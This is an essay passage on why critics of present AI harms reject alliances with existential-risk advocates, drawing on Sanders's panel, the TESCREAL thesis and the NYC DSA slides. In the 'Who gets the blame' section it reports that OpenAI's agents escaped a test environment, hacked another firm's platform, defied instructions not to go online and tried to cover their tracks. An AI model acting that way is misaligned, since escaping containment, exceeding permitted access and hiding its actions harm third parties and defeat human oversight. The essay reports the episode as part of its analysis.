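# Why some critics of AI refuse alliances with existential-risk advocates

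## Who the two camps are and why alliance became a question

People oppose the artificial intelligence (AI) industry for quite different reasons. Some campaign against harm that AI systems and their makers are already doing through surveillance, biased decisions, badly paid data work, job losses, and data centres' use of electricity and land. Others mainly fear existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both groups want governments to restrain the same few companies, but many campaigners against present harms refuse an alliance. They will not campaign beside people who warn of extinction, or take money from the donors who fund those warnings. Others in the same unions and left-wing organisations have decided to work with the existential-risk advocates.

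The quarrel came into the open on 29 April 2026, when Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, hosted a panel at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. The speakers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), included David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Two Chinese academics joined online. Sanders told the audience that the richest people in the world were "building a runaway train with no brakes". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already attacked him for inviting scientists from China, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists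 on AI* (2026) reported.

Five days later, a less predictable attack came from people who dislike the AI industry at least as much as Sanders does. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), host a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) and their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, played clips of the panel and groaned at them. Maréchal had attended a press conference that Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier and thought it "really on point", but she called the panel nonsense. Hanna complained that Sanders brought up data centres and labour only in asides, then spent the evening on "doomerism" (a "doomer", a mostly pejorative term here, is someone who expects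 or fears an AI catastrophe). Maréchal attributed his new associations to "the enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy", helped along by donors' money.

### The critical AI movement

"Critical AI movement" is a loose label for the people on Bender and Hanna's side of this argument. No organisation goes by that name. The label covers scholars, unions, civil-rights groups and local campaigners who oppose the AI industry over present harms and concentrated power. Their demands differ a good deal.

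Scholars such as Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, want regulation that forces companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for what those systems produce. Unions mostly want contracts that limit AI. In the Hollywood strikes of 2023, the unions' best-known success, actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and writers won a rule that studios may not replace them with generative AI. Local campaigners often want only to stop a company from building a data centre near them.

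These demands do not add up to a programme. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labour, doubted that even the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, could say clearly what AI policy the federation wants. Merchant said many in the labour movement see AI less as a novel technology than as the latest round of automation and workplace surveillance. That view is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will escape human control.

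The movement is also distinct from an academic field with nearly the same name. In *Critical AI*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *American Literature*, Raley and Rhee (2023) described "a field in formation" in which humanities scholars study data sets, algorithms and model architectures alongside the history and economics that produced them. They expect these scholars to have enough technical competence to follow code as well as cultural theory, and the questions they set out concern history, knowledge, aesthetics and interpretation. The field overlaps with the movement, since Raley and Rhee's survey includes Gebru's research on algorithmic bias. But a scholar can work in critical AI without campaigning for anything, and a resident who fights a data centre at a planning meeting may never have heard of the field.

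### AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates are people and groups who mainly aim to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Most of them fear superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental work and that its makers might be unable to control. Much of their money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people could live in it.

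This camp is no tidier than the other. Its older part consists of researchers inside AI companies, universities, think tanks and governments, who have mostly tried to make AI development safer without stopping it. Its newer part protests. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, sorts out the main organisations:

- PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general systems. It keeps its protests within the law.
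- ControlAI, also from 2023, runs advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians. It has persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on extinction risk.
- Stop AI broke away in 2024, by PauseAI's account because PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal protest. Police arrested three of its members in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Members of PauseAI object when journalists call them "anti-AI", and several say they like technology and want to stop only the most dangerous kind of development. A tenants' group fighting algorithmic rent-setting, or an illustrator whose work is in a training set, may want much more than that.

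Some of these groups also clash with the donors whom the critics distrust. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published plan to criticising Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work. A Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference to insult the speaker and the audience. Hostility to effective altruism therefore does not reliably show which camp a person belongs to.

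Émile P. Torres is the clearest case of someone who fits neither camp. Torres, a philosopher and historian of existential risk, has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". Torres and Gebru coined TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of ideologies including effective altruism and longtermism, and Prospect notes that they meant it as a criticism. Torres has also appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and posted a photograph in the group's T-shirt. These positions are consistent because Torres wants the companies to stop trying to build superintelligence and blames the AI safety community for helping to start the race.

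### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the extinction statement

The hostility between the two camps predates Sanders's interest in AI. In 2021 Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on large language models, the systems that now power chatbots. These models learn from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow others, and use those probabilities to produce new text. The paper compares them to a parrot that strings words together by chance and without understanding. It does not warn that AI might become too powerful. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* (2023) lists the dangers that concern Bender: power concentrated in few hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems.

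Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team when they worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, and she left the company in December 2020. She says Google fired her; Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. The dispute made the paper famous, but it was not always reported accurately. According to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, a 2023 news item, Google pushed out all four authors, though Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington. The paper's admirers saw the dispute as a lesson about who pays for AI research and what happens when the findings are unwelcome. It gave them reason to be wary of the next well-funded group to announce a concern about AI.

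By the summer of 2022, the division was clear enough that Piper (2022) explained it to general readers in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. One faction worked on "AI ethics", chiefly privacy and bias, and the other on "alignment", the problem of keeping control of AI systems as they become more powerful.

Two public letters followed in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute published the first, an appeal to all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly, according to the text reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The letter's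 first citation was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which remains the best short statement of why a critic of the industry might refuse such an alliance. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed them first. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they objected to the reasoning around the proposals. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the systems themselves. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and named three ongoing harms that the letter passed over: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media,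 and the concentration of power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants, gig workers and the workers who filter disturbing outputs.

Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." According to the same story, the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

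The second document, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The executives' support is less surprising given that the statement made no specific demand of their companies, whereas the March letter had asked companies to stop work. Critics nevertheless saw the executives' signatures as a sign of self-interest. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that it would be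 reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them.

In 2023 none of this mattered much in practice. The two sides could insult each other and go back to their own work, since neither needed the other.

### Why the safety groups began to look for partners

That changed in 2025 and 2026, first because the public turned against AI. In a June 2025 poll cited in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* (2026), half of American adults said AI's growing use made them more concerned than excited. In an NBC survey the following spring, 46% had a negative impression of AI and 26% a positive one. Layoffs added to the hostility. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported Meta's decision to cut a tenth of its staff alongside a national loss of about 150,000 technology jobs between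 2022 and 2025. People were also angry about data centres in their areas. Opponents blocked more than 25 projects in 2025, by one count that Understanding AI quotes. *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* (Weigel, 2026) reported that the governor of New York announced a moratorium on new data centres in July 2026.

Meanwhile, the safety advocates' older method was becoming less effective. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. As results of this "inside game", advocates could point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a British government institute that tests new models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But Donald Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to dilute and delay its law.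 The industry had also started to spend heavily on elections, and in August 2025 its backers launched a network of political committees with more than $100 million. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025) describes activists who concluded from all this that they needed outside pressure. Some went on hunger strike at the doors of AI companies.

Existential-risk advocates lacked numbers. On 21 March 2026, about 200 people marched in San Francisco in what Understanding AI called the largest AI safety protest in American history; earlier ones had drawn about 25. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, was aiming at AI companies' employees and did not try for the biggest possible crowd, so the figure understates the support he might have found. Still, six months earlier, hundreds of people had attended a planning meeting about one data centre in Howell Township, Michigan,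 which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred of them spoke against the project, and the meeting ran past two in the morning.

The safety groups' issue was also politically weak. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. With few members and an issue that ranked low with the public, the safety groups had an obvious interest in allying with campaigners who already drew crowds. Data-centre campaigners had much less need of an alliance, because they were winning without help from people who worry about superintelligence. This partly explains why supporters of an alliance have had to argue so hard for it.

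Sanders offered a route to an alliance because he had come to the subject through the critics' own causes. In December 2025 more than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a moratorium on data centres, citing electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them. His fear of superintelligence seems to owe more to scientists than to campaigners. Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI* reports an interview in which he traced it to a symposium with Hinton. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that after meeting technology leaders in California in February 2026, he said Congress had "not a clue" what was coming. His own article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, lists existential risk alongside deepfakes, electricity bills and scarce water as one more reason not to rush.

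By September Sanders was calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It helped him that OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test environment and hacked another company's platform. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) used the episode to argue that the left should take the danger seriously. Phillips was disputing a common view on the left that Sanders's alarm is "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps a technology's sellers by exaggerating its power. Merchant had already described Sanders's remarks on existential risk as "alienating among certain people on the labor left". In October, Capelouto (2026) reported in *How AI divided New York’s democratic socialists* that activists who all thought the industry was bad were split over why.

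### Four kinds of tie

People on both sides use "alliance" or "coalition" to describe arrangements that have little in common. At least four of these need to be distinguished, because an argument against one may not apply to another. For example, a union could sign a letter with PauseAI and still turn down a grant from Coefficient Giving.

The loosest form of alliance is a shared platform, where people appear at the same event or in the same photograph but remain free to want different things. In September 2026 Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both spoke at a gathering in Washington about the dangers of AI. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Sanders wanted Congress to legislate, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred executive action by Trump. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon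 call for curbs on AI*, judged their proposals far apart. Tegmark likes to joke about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", and a spokesman for his institute has said that the two are "fighting for the same thing". On this evidence, they share an audience and a sense of alarm about AI. Critics of shared platforms object mainly to the credibility that each guest lends the others.

A joint demand requires more, because several groups must endorse the same text or bill, though their reasons may differ. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the governor later vetoed. The union did not have to become an AI safety organisation to do so. But agreement on measures is not always enough. Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations and still denounced the letter, because signing it also meant endorsing its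 reasons.

Members of a formal coalition decide together who speaks for them and which compromises to accept, and each takes some of the blame for what the others do. PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a left-leaning British group, cooperated less closely when they organised a joint protest in February 2026, since a single march does not require a common strategy. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together despite its quarrels because its members share the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. She was unsure whether the various opponents of AI could ever agree on a goal.

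Funding differs from the other three because the parties are not equals. A donor can usually walk away more easily than the organisation whose salaries it pays, and the two need not appear together in public or agree on any demand. Maréchal is suspicious of the new alliance partly because of funding. She pointed to the money that effective altruists are putting into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and argued that it gives people in Washington a motive to find the alliance sensible. AI safety funders also support journalism, including some of the closest reporting on this dispute. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and the Future of Life Institute supports Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell also pays for reporting at Understanding AI, whose reporter disclosed the grant and said the centre had no influence over the work.

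## The case for refusing: ideology, political purpose and displaced responsibility

Maréchal would probably object to an alliance even if no money were involved. She thinks the safety advocates' central fear is fictional, their philosophy is dangerous, and their way of talking about AI protects the people who make it. Other critics have added arguments. Some of these arguments, if sound, are reasons to refuse even to share a stage with PauseAI, while others only give a union reason to read a bill carefully before endorsing it.

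### Shared enemies

Maréchal calls it a fallacy to conclude that progressives and effective altruists should be friends because they share an opponent. Progressives oppose the technology billionaires who back Trump, and effective altruists are, as she told Bender and Hanna, "beefing with the tech right". But two groups can oppose a third and still oppose each other. Bender added that neither effective altruists nor the tech right represent the interests of most people on the planet.

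Maréchal published an essay on the day they recorded the podcast, and it explains why she thinks the choice of friends matters so much at present. Maréchal (2026), in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, argued that the AI industry has a political project, which is to make labour unnecessary. Owners of capital have always needed workers to be alive and moderately healthy, and the economic argument for labour rights rests on that need. If machines remove the need, she expects the rights to go with it. She does not believe that people who are now cutting the social safety net will decide to pay everyone a basic income. She also lists executives who, in her view, enthusiastically support Trump's authoritarianism, and says that some of them turned to him because the Biden administration and the European Union were trying to regulate AI. (She counts Dario Amodei, the head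 of Anthropic, as an imperfect exception.)

From this she concludes that anyone judging a technology policy should ask who will carry it out. Her main example is the proposal to make websites verify their users' ages. Under a government that protected privacy, she says, people could have a productive debate about it. Under this government she would dismiss it completely, because the checks could tie people's online activity to their official identity, and federal agencies already buy data that they would otherwise need a subpoena to get.

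Maréchal does not apply the rule to the safety advocates' own proposals, but it would be highly relevant to them. According to Phillips, the bill that Sanders announced in September with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had set up a rigorous safety regime. Someone would have to run that regime and decide when it was rigorous enough. Readers who accept Maréchal's picture of Washington would have reason to ask what Trump's appointees might do with those powers, even if the danger is real.

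On the podcast, Maréchal herself reported a better argument for an alliance than having a common enemy. Colleagues in progressive nonprofits tell her that they should work with the safety advocates and guide them to care about racism and poverty too, because the same policies would address both groups' worries. Maréchal replied that this is impossible because existential risk "is made up". She said progressives could only invent a connection between their civil-rights proposals and the other side's "Skynet fantasy" and hope to be believed.

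That reply does not work. Suppose a bill would require AI companies to let outside inspectors examine their systems. People denied a flat by a biased system may benefit from the inspections, whatever fears lead other voters to support the bill. A tenants' group can back it and say in the same press release that it thinks superintelligence is nonsense. Maréchal has a good objection to campaigners who would feign a belief to win partners, but groups can ally on a single demand without doing that.

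Brian Merchant has more or less taken this position. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that nearly everyone at the leading laboratories thinks their systems could kill us all by the end of the decade. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) flatly denied that AI will exterminate the human race. He also thought the idea that AI could kill everyone might strengthen the movement against the big technology companies, whose actual conduct he considers bad enough on its own.

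Maréchal's argument is stronger against a formal coalition, whose members answer for one another, and against some shared platforms. The clearest case is the September gathering in Washington at which Sanders and Bannon both spoke. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders for appearing there, along with Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, and Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers. Amy Kremer, who organised the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, also took part. The site, the organ of a small Trotskyist international, described the event as the emergence of an alliance with "the fascist right". It is hostile to what it calls the union bureaucracy, so its view of Shuler's motives deserves little weight, but the guest list is a matter of fact. Anyone who thinks, as Maréchal does, that the main conflict in American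 politics is between fascism and democracy will not think any AI bill justifies appearing with Bannon. That objection has no bearing on whether a union should write to Congress with a safety group that also stays away from him.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres give a reason to think that the effective altruists' quarrel with the tech right is a quarrel within a family. They arrived at it while writing a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an ill-defined term for a system with something like the full range of human mental abilities. They kept having to break off, they said in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, to explain that some influential person belonged to several movements at once. Torres's example is Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, has close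 ties to the Rationalists, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. Its seven parts, as Torres explains them, are:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance the human organism radically.
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
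- Singularitarianism, a version of transhumanism that centres on the moment when an AI starts to improve itself and quickly leaves humans far behind.
- Cosmism, in its modern form the ambition to colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe itself.
- Rationalism, here the name of a community whose members try to make their own reasoning as good as possible.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, which Torres calls the "galaxy brain" of the bundle because it joins themes from the others into one view of what the future ought to look like.

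The historical part of the thesis concerns transhumanism, which Torres regards as central. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century hoped to change the population by influencing who had children. Some imagined going beyond the best possible human beings to a superior species that would come after humanity. Selective breeding takes many generations, but from the 1970s genetic engineering promised a faster way, and by the 1980s people were discussing nanotechnology too. Modern transhumanism took shape around these technologies in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

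Gebru said she had expected the connection between this history and AGI to be subtle and was surprised to find it direct. The connection is Ben Goertzel, who by Torres's account named AGI in a 2007 book, and who also wrote a Cosmist manifesto in which he looks forward to post-human beings. Torres adds that old prejudices survived along with the ideas. For instance, several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his writing on race and intelligence.

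Torres divides the TESCREAL movement into accelerationists, who want to build AGI as fast as possible, and doomers, the best known of whom is Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Torres's view, both camps want people to become digital and immortal and to spread through space, and they differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Maréchal applies the same division to American politics in 2026, describing the primaries as turning into a proxy war between "two rival TESCREAL camps". On this account, a union that joins the safety advocates has taken sides in a dispute among the people who started the race to build AGI. Gebru adds that effective altruists put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic, so people who feared the race also funded a company competing in it.

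The ideological ancestry of existential-risk advocacy proves little by itself. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics", but he also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers who now use them to detect racial bias in algorithms are not continuing his programme. Similarly, whether a superintelligent system would escape control depends on how such systems work, not on what transhumanists wrote in 1990. Ancestry also can't establish whether a particular person is sincere. Torres, for example, spent years in the longtermist community before becoming its best-known critic.

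In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the seven as loosely connected beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and questions whether grouping them under one name is informative. The label is often little help in choosing allies. By Torres's own account, the bundle includes both people who want to accelerate AI development and people who think it will probably kill everyone, and a legislator voting on a pause cares mostly about that difference. Even Maréchal conceded on the podcast that, after enough time listening to accelerationists, it can be refreshing to hear from people who think coexistence is better than extinction. Hanna replied, "What a low bar!" The label also fits much of the proposed coalition poorly. Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence, for example, would prevent the future that the TESCREAL movement supposedly exists to bring about.

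But ideology does affect what people will settle for. At Sanders's panel, Tegmark hoped that humanity could change course and still "get all the great upsides of AI". Some safety advocates want a pause so that somebody can later build superintelligence safely. For a union whose members fear replacement, an obedient machine that does every job is close to the worst outcome, and progress on the control problem may bring it sooner. A useful question for a prospective partner is therefore what they would want if superintelligence turned out to be controllable. Stop AI's supporters and Anthropic's would presumably give very different answers, although both fear extinction and the TESCREAL thesis groups their fears together.

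Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on where the ideas behind AGI came from. They write in their paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system with a specific application against standard principles. AGI has no specific application, so nobody can say what a proper safety test would be. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers working towards "safe AGI" have never seriously asked whether anyone should build it. This is a serious objection to the safety teams inside AI companies, but it is close to an endorsement of the groups that want a ban.

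The evidence supports a weaker version of the TESCREAL thesis, in which a partner's vision of the far future matters a great deal when that partner pays a group's salaries or has a vote on its strategy, but much less when both want the same clause in a bill. In its strongest form, the thesis would rule out every kind of tie, because every safety advocate would be working for the other side.

### Who gets the blame

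Maréchal's complaint about responsibility does not depend on anyone's philosophy. She told Bender and Hanna that when people discuss nuclear weapons, nobody talks as though the bombs had intentions, and everyone understands that human beings decide how many to build and when to use them. People who warn about superintelligence, she said, put all the agency in an imaginary future being and so overlook those who build, deploy, profit from and hype AI. In her own writing, she tries to be clear "that the problem here is people".

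The escape of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, shows what she means. Phillips writes that they collaborated and tried to cover their tracks during the hack, defying explicit instructions not to go online. The agents are the subject of nearly every verb. It would also be accurate to write that OpenAI built a test environment that failed to contain its product, and that another firm suffered for it. Phillips's version makes it easy to forget that OpenAI was responsible for the harm, but a version that mentions only OpenAI omits the alarming fact that nobody at the company told the agents to do this.

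AI executives have an obvious interest in accounts of the danger that leave out their own role. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, observed that Amodei and Sam Altman stress the existential threat from their technology while presenting themselves as "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger which someone else should prevent". He regards this as misdirection. The charge is plausible against executives, who could reduce the danger by telling their own staff to stop, but it is harder to apply to campaigners outside the companies, who have no such power.

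The charge of displaced responsibility also fits Sanders's panel badly. In the clips that Bender and Hanna played, Sanders blamed "the richest, most powerful people in the world" for the runaway train. Krueger said that autonomous systems are "being designed and built that way", and that building machines able to do everything people can do is "the goal of these AI companies". Bender acknowledged that Krueger does sound as though he is placing some accountability with the companies, but called this part of the "insidiousness", since it might explain how the safety advocates won Sanders over. If blaming the companies counts as evidence of a trick, it is hard to see what a safety advocate could say to rebut the charge.

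Hanna made a narrower point that holds up better. She said Krueger's focus on what the laboratories might create diverts attention from all the decision-makers in government and business who connect existing systems to things that matter. A benefits office that lets faulty software cut people's payments is responsible for the result, whether or not the software is intelligent. A campaign aimed only at the makers of superintelligence would do nothing about that office.

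A warning that AI may act unpredictably can also increase its makers' responsibility. A company that has told the Senate its product might escape control will struggle to claim later that it could not have foreseen an escape. Companies do try to blame the machine. In 2024, after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. This is only one small case, but it suggests that courts can hear that a machine did something and still consider the responsibility of whoever deployed it.

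Bender's separate objection to the nuclear comparison was that governments in arms treaties make promises about their own actions, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would consist of promises about private companies. She is right about arms treaties, but some other treaties do cover private companies. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and private companies made most of those chemicals.

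The responsibility argument is about wording, so a critic can usually address it by changing the words. It is a good reason not to sign a text like the 2023 extinction statement, which named no company, but a poor reason to refuse to support a bill that imposes duties on OpenAI by name or description. A critic who shares a platform with Krueger can also use her own speaking time to talk about the benefits office.

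### What happens to demands under the heading of safety

Brian Chen starts his argument from the possibility that an alliance might succeed. He is policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety broadly enough to cover threats to humanity as a whole as well as harm to individuals and communities. Many campaigners were pleased that she had mentioned present harms. Chen thought the broad definition was smart politics and also a trap, for reasons he drew from the history of American policing.

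The history comes from *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration sought to protect Black Americans from white mobs in the name of a "right to safety and security", which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this phrase made lawful state violence respectable. Reformers who had wanted to end racial violence ended up discussing whether the police had followed the correct procedures, and the natural remedy for bad procedure was a more modern police force. On this reading, government measures meant to advance equality helped to fill the prisons.

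Chen expects something similar to happen with AI. A warehouse worker, for example, might object to software that tracks her every movement because she wants less surveillance and more power over how she works. If lawmakers treat her complaint as a safety problem, they can answer it with a software audit, a risk assessment and an annual report. Once the software passes, she has no complaint that the law recognises, though the company is still tracking her. Chen summarised the likely outcome as "standards here, reporting requirements there", while companies continue to extract data and workers continue to lose power. He does not deny that AI should be safe, and he praises the people who are making it safer, but he thinks that people who care about present harms should not adopt the shared banner.

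Less than a year later, Wang (2024) interpreted the same speech in nearly the opposite way in *Contesting AI Safety*. Harris had asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs. Wang saw this as an act of resistance, since Harris had gone to a summit mainly about catastrophe and asked, in effect, whose safety the delegates had in mind. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing exactly what it means. President Biden's executive order could therefore cover both civil rights and biological weapons. Wang admits that a vague word can also serve those in power, as when American officials describe competition with China as a safety issue.

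Trump rescinded the order before anyone could see whether its civil-rights provisions would have a real effect or only produce paperwork, so Chen's evidence is one historical analogy. The analogy is worrying because the mechanism it describes could operate even if everyone in the alliance were honest.

Safety law can include more than audits, however. SB 1047, the California bill that SAG-AFTRA supported, would have let the state's attorney general sue developers. But the bill also gives Chen's side some support. As Wang notes, it was mainly concerned with mass casualties and very large financial losses. Liability meets Chen's objection only if the people he worries about can use it, and SB 1047 offered nothing to someone whom a hiring algorithm had wrongly rejected.

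Chen was also writing when most prominent safety advocates were asking for tests and standards, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence. But Murakawa's distinction between lawless and lawful violence might still apply to a ban. If Congress outlaws superintelligence, companies may find it easier to present everything short of it as acceptable, including the software that tracks the warehouse worker. Hanna raised a similar worry about Tegmark, who in her view would be content with the companies' power so long as they gave up their most dangerous project.

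Other writers on the left doubt that new safety law is necessary. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when the government could use the laws it already has. They suspected that the companies' finances might explain the sudden talk of a slowdown better than safety does. Existing laws can be enforced without an alliance to pass new ones. But enforcement usually follows an injury, and people who fear an irreversible catastrophe will not be satisfied with the right to sue afterwards. The two camps therefore need different laws on this point, though a legislature could pass both.

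Chen's argument is therefore a guide to joint demands and formal coalitions, where someone has to decide what a bill contains and what its supporters will trade away. A union that follows his reasoning could still campaign with safety advocates, provided it wrote its own demands into the bill, such as a limit on surveillance and a worker's right to sue, and withdrew if its partners settled for an audit instead.

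### "The same story"

The most sweeping argument for refusal reached a large audience on 10 September 2026, when the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) posted a series of slides on Instagram. According to Powell (2026), in *Bernie Sanders links Susan Rice to AI safety split*, the slides began, "AI alarmism and AI hype are the same story." The chapter argued that both keep people's attention on a science-fiction future to distract them from real harms in the present. The post received more than 25,000 likes and some angry replies, including one that called it a "horrible and dangerous take". Powell's article is a thin source, and its text never explains why the headline names Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, but Capelouto also reported that AI had divided the chapter.

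The slides came from the NYC DSA chapter's Tech Action Working Group, which says on its website that it is developing a socialist perspective on technology and looking for ways to challenge the industry's growing power. The group has also campaigned for better internet access in the city. Bender and Hanna had already equated AI's boosters and doomers, describing them as two sides of the same coin in a KQED interview about their book *The AI Con*. Two weeks after the DSA post, Marx (2026) wrote in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* that generative AI is harming people today and that nobody needs to waste time on science-fiction scenarios.

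Boosters and doomers both believe that AI is becoming enormously powerful, but sharing that premise does not make their positions the same. Companies that sell nuclear reactors and protesters who oppose them also agree that uranium contains a lot of energy.

The working group also claimed that both stories exist "to distract you". This may be true of an executive with shares to sell, but it is implausible of people who went on hunger strike outside the companies' offices, and even more so of Sanders. In March, months before he proposed to ban superintelligence, he introduced a bill to halt new data centres and tied it to federal protection for "the future of humanity". People can distract others without meaning to, but then the complaint is about the effects of their warnings rather than their motives.

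Alan Dang of the working group defended the post in much more moderate terms than the slides used. Dang said that AI has become "the latest tool of capitalist exploitation", that its damage is clear across the country, and that socialists do not trust the companies to write their own regulations. Most members of PauseAI could agree with at least the last point, and nothing in Dang's defence implies that alarm and hype are the same.

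Alexander McCoy, a Democratic strategist who works on AI, answered that the people who worry about superintelligence are also working on current harms, and that AI's growing abilities are "not fake or hype". Sanders is a good example of someone who does both. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which did not address exploited data workers, is a reasonable counterexample.

If the working group is right, critics should refuse every kind of tie with safety advocates, because even a joint appearance would help the companies advertise. This is the most demanding argument for refusing, and the one that depends most on facts the group did not supply. The group would need to show that the warnings are exaggerated and that people who hear them stop caring about surveillance at work or the price of electricity.

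## The claim that people harmed by AI should set the priorities

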